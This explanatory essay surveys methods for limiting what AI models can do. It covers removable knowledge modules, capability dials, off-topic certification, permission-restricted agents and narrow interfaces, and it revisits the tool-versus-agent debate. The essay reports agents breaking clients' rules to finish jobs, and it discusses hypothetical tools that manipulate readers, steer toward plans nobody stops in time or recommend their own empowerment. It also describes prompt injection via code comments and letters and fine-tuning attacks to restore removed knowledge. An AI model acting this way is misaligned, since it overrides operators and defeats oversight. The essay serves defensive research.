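A developer that wants to sell virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from booking services needs two models, if it relies on filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose getting both from one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each dual-use field. The output of such a layer is

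*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m*<sub>*i*</sub> *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the large general part, which is always on, so *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1. The other *E*<sub>*i*</sub> are the modules, and each *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, there are 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

When the model trains on virology text, it makes predictions using both the general weights and the virology module. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches update the general weights (half in the main experiment), so the separation is partial. Updating the general weights more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in them after the module is removed. On general text, the model sometimes runs with a random module switched on, which trains the general weights to work with or without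 one.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each field had its own module. When they deleted a module, the model predicted text from that field about as badly as a model that had never trained on it, while general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Producing the five configurations they compared by filtering the training data would have taken five training runs. Virology performance also held steady when they switched on all four modules together, although training had never used that combination.

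In another test, half of the labels were missing, and GRAM did clearly better than filtering. Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. On the removed fields, where lower is better, GRAM's ratio was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering.

A ratio of 0.60 is still far from zero. Much of the knowledge needed to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which the model keeps. These scores can't show whether someone could still get practical help from the model, and neither Roland and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues tested that directly.

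A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM on many of these tests. It trains a model on filtered data, then adds each field with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. GRAM did better when several fields were on at once and when labels were missing. Both methods resisted an attempt to restore the lost fields by fine-tuning, while an unlearning method called MaxEnt lost most of its effect. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens, roughly a 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more.

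Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on a removed field, and the less fine-tuning restored. Fine-tuning may have restored less partly because the attacker's data stayed fixed while the models and their training data grew. In their summary, they add that the larger models were still better at the removed fields than the smaller ones.

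Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used GRAM in any production model. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues also don't know how the modules would be affected by the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The clinic can't use a model without that training, but the training might make the modules less separate.

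### A dial on the weights

Rauba and colleagues try to limit the model anew for each request, without fixing a list of subjects before training. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, that turn one list of numbers into another. Rauba and colleagues replace such a matrix *W* with a sum of simple components and use only the first *g* of them:

*W*(*g*) = Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*g*</sup> *B*<sub>(:,*i*)</sub> *A*<sub>(*i*,:)</sub>

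Here *B*<sub>(:,*i*)</sub> is the *i*th column of one matrix and *A*<sub>(*i*,:)</sub> is the *i*th row of another. Multiplying the column by the row gives a matrix of the original size. The model uses all its components at the highest setting of *g* and fewer at lower settings.

Removing one component of a matrix can erase the difference between two inputs. Suppose a matrix is the sum of two components, the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 1) and the column (0, 1) times the row (0, 3). With both components, the input (1, 0) gives (2, 1) and the input (0, 1) gives (2, 4). With only the first, both inputs give (2, 1), so later layers cannot distinguish them, however someone words the request.

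Removing components from an ordinary trained model ruins it. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model at two settings in each training step, the full one and a random lower one, so that it learns to work at every setting. A separate rule chooses *g* for each request. They tried several rules on small models trained for simple puzzles. The table shows results for one puzzle, in which the model decides whether a long string of letters contains a given short one. The results are averaged over three accuracy targets.

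| Rule for choosing *g* | Pythia-1B: accuracy | Pythia-1B: average *g* | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: average *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 100% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always the lowest | 76% | 128 | 97% | 128 |
| One fixed setting, chosen in advance | 92% | 597 | 97% | 128 |
| Start low, go up a step when unsure | 89% | 291 | 97% | 128 |
| Start low, jump to the highest when unsure | 90% | 859 | 98% | 135 |

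For Pythia, raising the setting in steps gave nearly the accuracy of the best fixed setting with half the components, though hard puzzles took more than one run of the model. Rauba and colleagues also count Llama's results as a success, because the model kept almost all of its skill with a sixteenth of the components. For security, this is a drawback, because a low setting doesn't guarantee that an ability has gone.

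Another drawback of the rules that respond to uncertainty is that they allow more computation for harder requests, and a forbidden request may well be hard. A patient who asked the clinic's assistant a difficult chemistry question could get more of the model than one who asked about opening hours. The design allows a ceiling that depends on who is asking, but in the experiments the amount of computation depended on the prompt alone.

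Rauba and colleagues also used their method to target particular subjects. In a model with half a billion parameters, they searched for layers where cutting components lowered exam scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology. The search penalised any cut that lowered a protected subject's score by more than one percentage point. They found combinations that worked and report no damage elsewhere, but the search did not penalise damage to abilities outside the protected subjects.

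Rauba and colleagues tested whether a low setting of the dial removes an ability or only hides it. They told a model to write a poem about the moon instead of answering a puzzle. At high settings, a simple probe could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity, so the model had computed the answer without giving it. At the lowest settings, the probe did little better than chance, which is good evidence that the computation wasn't taking place. Although the dial reduces what a patient can reach, it leaves all the weights in place, and whoever controls it can turn it up again. The researchers also warn that people may recover suppressed abilities through clever prompting or fine-tuning.

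### A block-list in the weights

Data filtering, selective gradient masking and GRAM all begin with a list of subjects to remove, so any subject not on the list stays available. If the clinic's assistant had virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp switched off, it would still write a student's essay. To confine it to appointments this way, the developer would have to name and label every other subject in the training data.

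More modules would help a little. Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 topics on children's stories, and the removed topics were still clearly distinguishable from the retained ones, though removal became somewhat less complete. A developer might instead put every subject in its own module and switch on only one. An older method, DEMix, comes close to this because it has no shared general part. It did badly in Roland and colleagues' tests when some subjects had little data, because each module had to learn basic language by itself. A shared part avoids this problem, but one that can interpret "any morning after my blood test" can also interpret many requests unrelated to the clinic.

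Rauba and colleagues' dial is closer to an allow-list, because the model starts with little capability and gets more when the task requires it. But they stress that there is no reason to expect a given number of components to match a given ability. For example, setting the dial low enough for booking doesn't select the components used for booking.

These methods suit blocking a few dangerous subjects better than keeping a product on topic. A developer that serves thousands of booking services and shops could switch off advanced virology for all of them, and hardly any would notice. That would protect against much more serious misuse than someone getting a shop's assistant to write an essay for free.

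The list also has to consist of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered toxic text out of the training data, as other researchers had done, and found that this didn't reliably make a model harder to turn toxic. They suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special information to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can't remove a tendency to deceive patients in the same way.

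### When the dangerous part is also the useful part

Some abilities are hard to separate because the same skill has both good and bad uses. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities entangled. For example, much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A model trained without text about weapons may still learn enough from the remaining text to help make one, but filtering out everything relevant would make the model useless to biologists.

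Cybersecurity skills may be even harder to switch off. Roland and colleagues trained a removable module on cybersecurity research papers but left ordinary code in the general training data, because the model needed it to learn to program. Most of the skill needed to find a weakness in code is the ability to read it closely enough to fix it. A code scanner needs that ability, so these methods can't help there.

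Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when abilities overlap substantially, and Anthropic calls this entanglement the deeper open problem. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing may offer better trade-offs than filtering, because it could isolate a smaller set of abilities. They also suggest leaving the module in place and monitoring it. If the part of the network that handles virology becomes very active during a conversation about appointments, the developer can step in. Monitoring would give the developer a warning even when removal has failed, but it still works only if the ability is concentrated in one part of the network.

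### Getting the knowledge back

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers, and their filtered models did well when given the abstract along with the question. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, and the two defences together covered more attacks than either alone. None of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the text.

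O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage can read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is true of a fact that someone can look up and use directly, but it is less convincing for a long technical paper, which an untrained reader might need the model to explain. They also suggest that a developer could make use of the weakness by leaving sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a database that the model may consult only for trusted users. Shilov and colleagues expect their masked models to have the same weakness, and present masking as one layer of defence among several.

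A very capable model might not need the passage, because it could work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows. In the discussion of Roland and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong, someone asks whether GRAM remains useful once models can do this or can keep learning after release. The reply is that it does, even if an attacker feeds a model large amounts of virology so that it can derive the rest. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can see that material and intervene. The attacker also has to use computing power to process millions of tokens that an unrestricted model would not need.

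This addresses the worry about supplied text better than the worry about reasoning. A model that derives a method from general chemistry needs no suspicious input, so the developer would have to catch the method in the model's reasoning or answer. Developers cannot monitor how people use models that anyone can download. How well current models could work out removed knowledge is unknown, because the experiments on removal used models of at most about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of 2026. Roland and colleagues found that larger models remain better at removed fields in absolute terms, which suggests that general training makes up for some of the loss.

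The clinic's assistant is fairly well protected here, because it reads messages and a calendar and has no web search to fetch a virology paper. A patient could still paste one into the chat, unless the software around the model limits what messages can contain.

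## Is it safer to limit what goes in and what comes out?

The clinic's software firm can't change the weights of a model it rents, but it can decide what text reaches the model, what form a reply must take, and which data and tools the model's output can affect. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, so they hold even when the model fails to detect an off-topic request or a planted instruction.

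### Menus instead of a chat box

Suppose the clinic replaces its chat box with menus for the doctor, the reason for the visit and the preferred week. With two doctors, six reasons and eight weeks, a patient can send only 96 different requests. The firm can test all of them in a day, whereas nobody could test every message a patient might type.

A service that fixes both the input and the output hardly needs a language model. Clinics had online booking forms long before they had chatbots, and the model was useful because it could understand requests like "any morning after my blood test". A more useful design fixes either the input or the output and leaves the other open.

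The clinic could, for example, let the model read whole referral letters but accept only the name of one of its eight departments as a reply. The surrounding software discards anything else. An instruction planted in a letter might then send a patient to the wrong department, but it can't make the system e-mail the patient list or write malicious code. A choice among eight departments carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is less than it takes to specify one letter of the alphabet. A fixed format doesn't make the choice correct, so a patient with a heart problem could still be sent to dermatology.

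The clinic could also limit the input to a fixed set of choices and leave the output open. If patients choose from a list of 30 procedures to find out how to prepare, the model can write the 30 leaflets in advance and a nurse can correct them, so no patient's request reaches the model.

Many products need to take in and produce a lot of text. A code scanner has to read an entire program and then explain what is wrong with it, so neither its input nor its output can be limited to a fixed list of options.

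### A code scanner that customers can't prompt

Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong offensive cyber skills, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. On August 21, 2026, it began running the model inside Claude Security, a scanner open to its enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build the model into their own products.

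A Claude Security customer selects a code repository and starts a scan. Mythos reads the code and returns a list of findings, each with a category from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. To apply a fix, the customer opens Claude Code, a separate programming tool that uses whatever models the customer's organisation already has access to. A person must review and approve every patch. In partners' products, Mythos will also run in the background on a defined task, and the user will receive only what the product is meant to deliver.

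Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. It considers the risk "much lower" if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. Someone using a patching tool, for example, cannot ask Mythos for an exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack a system).

Anthropic handled the same problem differently in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, which blocks dual-use cyber work. Blocking requires safeguards to distinguish requests by purpose, and defenders often need the same kinds of help as attackers. The scanner doesn't need to make that distinction because the customer only chooses the code.

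Anthropic's argument is plausible. Most attempts to steer a model involve rewording a request until something works, and the scanner doesn't let customers do that. But the announcement contains no measurements, so "much lower" is a judgement about the design. A test could give one group of skilled attackers the scanner and another group direct access to Mythos, and compare how much damage each could do to the same software.

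Three problems would remain even if the interface worked perfectly.

The scanner's findings are dual-use, since a list of flaws sorted by severity is as useful to an intruder as to the owner. The intruder would still have to write the exploit, alone or with another model, but finding the flaw is often a large part of the work. Restricting the scanner to reporting flaws doesn't help here, because the intruder wants that same report.

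It therefore matters a lot whose code a customer scans. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for scanning "code you own", but the announcement doesn't explain how ownership is checked. Having a copy is weak evidence of ownership, since anyone can copy open-source software, and hospitals and utilities use a lot of it. The check also has to happen outside the model, because the model receives only the code.

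The code may also contain planted instructions. The customer can't type a prompt, but the model reads the code, comments and documentation from everyone who contributed to the program, usually including strangers who wrote its libraries. Anthropic doesn't discuss this in the announcement, although it mentions measures in partners' products to verify that the model stays within its intended scope.

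The scanner's narrow output limits what a planted instruction could achieve. If the instruction made the scanner produce a harmful patch, the reviewer might notice. The reviewer is much less likely to notice if the instruction makes the scanner overlook a flaw, because there is no finding to review. The owner could check for this by comparing the results with those of a conventional scanner, which doesn't follow instructions in comments.

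### A small model that vets a large one

A product that has to reply in free text can't rely on a fixed format, and the only evidence that a filter trained to recognise off-topic replies will work is its success rate on past tests. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) sought a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible prompt, including attacks not yet invented.

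Their method, VALID, uses two models. The large model *L* is a capable general-purpose one. The guide *G* is a much smaller model that learned only from text about the permitted subject. When a user sends a prompt *x*, the large model proposes a reply *y*, which is *N*<sub>*y*</sub> tokens long. The system then compares how likely each model was to produce that reply, and accepts it only if

log₂ [ *L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*) ] ≤ *kN*<sub>*y*</sub>

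The operator chooses *k*, and a lower value makes the test stricter. If the reply fails, the large model generates another, up to *T* times, after which the system returns a refusal. The guide isn't given the prompt, so a user can't manipulate it directly.

Emde and colleagues prove that the combined system *M* then obeys this bound:

for every *x*: *M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*kN*<sub>*y*</sub></sup> · *T* · *G*(*y*)

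On any one attempt, the large model proposes *y* with probability *L*(*y* | *x*). If that is more than 2<sup>*kN*<sub>*y*</sub></sup> times *G*(*y*), the system rejects the reply and the user never sees it. If the system accepts the reply, its probability was at most that limit. Over *T* attempts, the total probability is therefore at most *T* times the limit, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

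For a reply of ten tokens, with *k* = 2 and *T* = 1, the large model's probability for the reply may be at most 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the guide's. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the large model gives each token a probability of 0.1, whether or not the reply is on topic. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic.

- For the on-topic reply, the ratio is (0.1 / 0.05)<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, so it passes.
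- For the off-topic reply, the ratio is (0.1 / 0.01)<sup>10</sup> = 10 billion, so it fails.

The bound for the off-topic reply is 2<sup>20</sup> × 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>−14</sup> (one in 100 trillion). An attacker gains nothing by finding a prompt that makes the large model certain to give this reply, because that raises the ratio to 10<sup>20</sup>, even further above the threshold for rejection.

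Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using Llama-3 8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters, which they trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from medical research. They took the off-topic texts from a general question-answering dataset, leaving out its medical categories. At the setting that best separated the two kinds of text, the system rejected 99% of the off-topic texts and 1% of the medical ones. In this test and two others, on Shakespeare and computing news, they also set *k* so that the system rejected 10% of permitted texts. At that setting, 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10<sup>−10</sup>.

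On its own, the guide answers medical questions much worse than the large model does. It is an example of how a narrow model, trained on one subject, may be too weak to serve patients but still good enough to recognise text outside that subject.

Tighter guarantees reduced the number of correct answers. Emde and colleagues counted an exam question as correct only if the large model answered it correctly and the system accepted a full written version of the correct answer.

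| Largest bound for any off-topic text in the test set | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| No guarantee | 73.4% |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 66.7% |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10<sup>−9</sup> for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply from a given set per year. Judging by the table, a medical chatbot with a bound this tight would lose a large share of its correct answers.

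Their example also overstates the protection, because the bound covers each text separately. If an operator worries about 1,000 particular replies, each with a bound of 10<sup>−9</sup>, the chance of getting one of them could be as high as one in a million per request. There are far too many off-topic texts to add up the bounds for all of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of ten tokens, and although most are gibberish, even a soup recipe can be worded in a great many ways. Emde and colleagues say they can't calculate this total, and they estimate the worst case from a finite test set instead. The guarantee is therefore real, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot will almost never go off topic.

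The guide isn't given the question, so it can't assess whether a reply is appropriate. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is fine if the user asked how often to file a report, but terrible if the user asked how often to shower. The problem would be worse at the clinic, where "Yes, that's fine" is an ordinary reply to a patient who wants to come at nine but a dangerous one to a patient who wants to double her dose. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply, so that the guide could detect off-topic replies.

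The guide also captures little of a text's meaning. It may rate two similar sentences with opposite meanings as about equally likely, so it won't stop false or harmful statements within the permitted subject.

### Limiting what an agent can touch

For an agent, the important output is often an action, and an operator can limit actions more precisely than topics. Caldwell and colleagues found that agents often broke a client's written rules when that was the only way to finish the job. But an agent can't break a rule against reassigning tickets if its account lacks permission to change a ticket's owner.

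Limiting a model's permissions is also a defence against prompt injection. Training teaches a model to ignore planted instructions, but the model sometimes follows them anyway. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that text from strangers will sometimes influence the model, and tries to limit what that influence can do.

In LACUNA, the agent acts by writing short pieces of code. The developer writes a program in the language Scala and leaves gaps in it, each with a task description and the type of result needed, such as a number or a list of dates. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, checks this code before any of it runs. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

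The model's code can use only the functions and data available at that point in the program. Suppose the clinic's program provides two functions there, one that finds free slots and one that books them. If a referral letter leads the model to write code that calls a function for listing patients, the compiler rejects the code because no such function is available.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model has to subtract 50 from an account balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number, but its code subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence. In many systems, the subtraction would already have happened by the time the error appeared. In LACUNA, the compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance is still 100.

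Optional checks control access to files, networks and other resources. Each permission is a value in the program, and code can open a file only if it holds the matching value. Different stages of a job can therefore have different permissions. While the model's code reads a referral letter, it can hold permission to read that file but not to use the network, so it cannot send the letter anywhere. The compiler also prevents the code from keeping a permission after the stage ends, for instance by returning a function that could still open files.

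The same checks can keep private data from the model itself. A clinic that uses a model on another company's servers may not want that company to receive patients' letters. The program can put the text of a letter in a sealed container. Only code without permission to write files, print or use the network may process that text. The outside model plans the analysis without seeing the letter, and a second model on the clinic's own computers can then read the letter inside the container.

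These guarantees depend on blocking Scala commands that let a program look up functions by name while it runs or start other programs outside the compiler's control. Zhao and colleagues recommend a "safe mode" that forbids both. The permission checks also rely on a part of Scala that is still experimental.

### The cost in finished tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with an ordinary agent on 392 customer-service tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA completed 76.0% of them and the ordinary agent 90.0%. The researchers call these results "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 percentage points. The gap was 22 points on the retail tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA completed 29.1% of all the tasks and the ordinary agent 33.2%.

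Most of this loss may come from Scala's requirements rather than from the permissions. The compiler rejected 22% of the code that DeepSeek's model wrote for the retail tasks and 89% of what Gemini wrote for the telecoms tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. If so, models that are better at programming should narrow the gap.

The researchers tested LACUNA against attackers using AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which the material an agent reads contains planted instructions. They compared it with two earlier defences, TACIT and CaMeL. Some of the same researchers built TACIT. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to stop prompt injection through the design of the system around the model. The table gives the percentage of users' tasks that each system finished and how many of the 949 attacks succeeded.

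| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 53 | 54 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 57 | 51 | 40 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63 | 56 | 43 | 64 | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 63 | 81 | 69 | 74 | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59 | 53 | 48 | 69 | 1 |
| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66 | 56 | 50 | 71 | 1 |

All three systems stopped more than 99% of the attacks, a strong result next to the refusal rates of instructed chatbots. But the table doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have worked without a defence or how many more tasks the agent would have finished. The figures for CaMeL and TACIT come from those systems' own papers, so small differences between the systems may not mean much. A system can also block attacks but finish few tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL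 let no attack through in the travel tasks, but it finished only 1.4% of those tasks.

CaMeL finished 54% of the workspace tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81% with o4-mini, while the number of successful attacks hardly changed. An operator who finds that such a defence leaves too many tasks unfinished might get more from changing the model than from loosening the permissions.

Some attacks still succeeded against LACUNA, and Zhao and colleagues regard this as consistent with a limit of the whole approach. An attacker who influences the model can misuse any permission the task needs, and a developer who grants more than that gives the attacker more to work with. The compiler enforces the permissions the developer grants, but it can't determine which ones the task needs.

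At the clinic, the assistant needs permission to move appointments. If that permission covers the whole calendar, a planted instruction could cancel every appointment on Thursday. Limiting it to the logged-in patient's appointments could reduce the damage to one visit. The firm could also restrict the assistant's e-mails to the address in the patient's record, so that only she would hear about the cancellation. But with the narrower calendar permission, a mother who logs in couldn't use the assistant to book for her son. Someone has to decide whether to widen the permission for her or ask her to telephone.

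### Binance's internal AI tool

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 looks like a test case for the danger of broad permissions. The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's crypto wallet team downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the team members' roles. In September, they gained control of another engineer's computer through a fake job interview. According to Binance's own report, as recounted in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools on October 20 to compromise the machines of two colleagues. One of these machines held a stored credential that allowed its holder to deploy software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to launch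 the theft, taking about $6.3 billion (AsiaOne, 2026, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack*).

Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne describes what the AI tool was allowed to do before the attack, so their accounts don't give enough detail to judge whether tighter limits would have stopped it. One hint is that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Its co-chief executive also said on November 28 that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during its push into AI that year and would now tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). A second-hand report, InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), attributes to her the view that the theft may be linked to overly broad access granted while Binance introduced its AI tools, but adds that nobody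 has established the final technical cause.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, describes every step apart from the use of the AI tool as conventional, including an overly broad permission to deploy software. That permission belonged to an engineer's token, not to the AI tool. Tighter limits on the tool might have kept the attackers away from the two colleagues' machines on October 20, but the token would still have been available to anyone who reached the engineer's computer by another route.

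## Is a tool safer than an agent?

The strictest way to limit a model's permissions is to grant it none. The clinic's assistant would then be a tool AI that only lists the free slots for a receptionist to book. A planted instruction could still make the list wrong, but it couldn't cancel anyone's appointment. Since the early 2010s, people who study the risks of AI have argued about whether tools would still be safe if they became far more capable than their users.

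### The case for tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. In one part of his critique, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute assumed an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, would be an agent.

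Karnofsky's main example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating the action *A* that would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data *D*. A tool then displays *A*, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries out *A*.

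His argument rests on five premises:

- Programmers can separate the calculation from the action. In most modern software, they could replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display.
- A tool has no reason to deceive. Neither of its steps is an instruction to make *P* high in the real world, so it may misread a question but won't try to trick anyone.
- People can inspect a tool's answer and its reasoning before anything happens.
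- Tools would be "extraordinarily useful", even for working out how to build a safe agent.
- Practically all software can run as a tool and usually does, so people should expect AGI to work that way too.

Karnofsky concludes that the institute, which hoped to build a well-designed agent, was promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development. He also distinguishes a tool, which has no goal, from an "oracle", by which he means either an agent locked in a box or one whose goal is to answer questions.

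### Plans that nobody can check

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute mainly disputes the premise that people can inspect a tool's answer. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced tool might recommend a DNA sequence that produces a cancer-curing protein, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. People would have to trust the answer without checking it, and a harmful plan does the same damage whether a person or a machine carries it out.

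Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. For example, a receptionist can quickly see whether a proposed appointment slot is free. Yudkowsky's objection applies to answers that people could neither produce nor check themselves, which are also the ones that would make a general tool so useful.

One remedy is to require a plan that people can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this creates a new problem, because the program then has to choose explanations by their effect on the reader. He borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The tool's answer is that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

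Whether a tool would produce such an answer depends on what it scores. Suppose the tool advises patients with back pain. An exercise programme would help 90% of those who followed it, but only 10% of patients would follow it. A pill would help 60%, and everyone would take it.

| What the tool scores | Exercise | Pill |
|---|---|---|
| Effect if the patient follows the advice | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Effect of displaying the advice | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |

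A tool that scores advice by what would happen if someone followed it recommends exercise, and persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. If the tool instead scores what would happen after someone reads the advice, a more persuasive description raises the score, even if it is less accurate. Karnofsky had the first kind of tool in mind. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposes that a fixed procedure that doesn't itself maximise anything should print the plan and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, carry them out by other means, and automate more only after the program had proved reliable.

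Yudkowsky doubts that a fixed procedure could describe effects well. Every plan has countless effects, and a useful description mentions only those that people care about. If one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection, the tool will mention the loss only if it can recognize that the music matters to her. Karnofsky replies that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its developers built a display that people understand. Yudkowsky thinks Google Maps is too easy a case. The winning entry in a competition to predict film ratings for Netflix blended 107 algorithms, and he expects any one of its recommendations to be much harder to explain than a route.

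Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, came to a similar view in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argues that a tool's safety depends almost entirely on its summaries of the plans it proposes. People can't train it to summarise well by picking the best summary from a list, because they don't know what the plans would do. They could train it on small problems, but that wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole world. Armstrong does find one advantage in tools. If a plan required killing people one after another, an agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would notice and stop. However, a tool that takes this into account will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He concludes that a tool is "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much".

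His conclusion assumes a superintelligent tool that scores plans by what would actually happen once people saw them. As one commenter on his post points out, the conclusion is much weaker for a tool that scores plans as if people would carry them out faithfully. But it is hard to make sure that a very capable system scores plans only in this way.

### The tool as part of the plan

In a later post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong disputes the idea that a tool will stay a tool. If people ask for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they control, those resources include money, energy and the tool itself, which may be the most powerful of them. For almost any goal, the best plan will therefore make heavy use of the tool, and the most direct way to do so is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might have people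 copy the software into another system or consult the tool so often that they end up doing whatever it recommends.

A tool can recommend that it be given more control without having any desire for power. An honest search for the best plan can lead to that recommendation if the search covers plans that involve the tool. Many tools don't meet that condition. Google Maps can't suggest that the driver put it in charge of the car, because it searches only for routes. A clinic's assistant that can only output a list of appointment slots can't propose reorganising the clinic.

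Commenters also ask why a tool told to make a finite number of things "and stop" would recommend an agent that never stops. The reply is that the instruction to stop ends the tool's own calculation but doesn't limit the effects of its plan. The commenters don't settle how far the argument applies beyond simple made-up cases. It is strongest for a tool that can take any question and give any answer, and restricting either one weakens it.

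### Speed, learning and demand

Yudkowsky also disputes the premise that most software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without it. He argues that people notice the software that displays things to them, but that most software acts on its own because human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little.

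Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, develops this into two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is economic. If a human step takes a fraction *h* of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, so better software can at most double its speed. At the clinic, suppose a receptionist takes four minutes to make a booking, including one minute to confirm the details. An assistant that does everything else instantly makes bookings four times as fast, but any further gain requires removing the receptionist's check.

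The person using the tool may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. Strong players at first chose most of the moves, and later picked from moves the programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He expects supervisors of other systems to lose their skills in the same way and approve whatever the machine recommends.

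Customers usually want results rather than advice. For example, people ask for directions because they want to get somewhere. Gwern therefore expects agents to displace tools unless agents are considerably worse, though law and fear of disaster may slow this. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow services would instead win economically.

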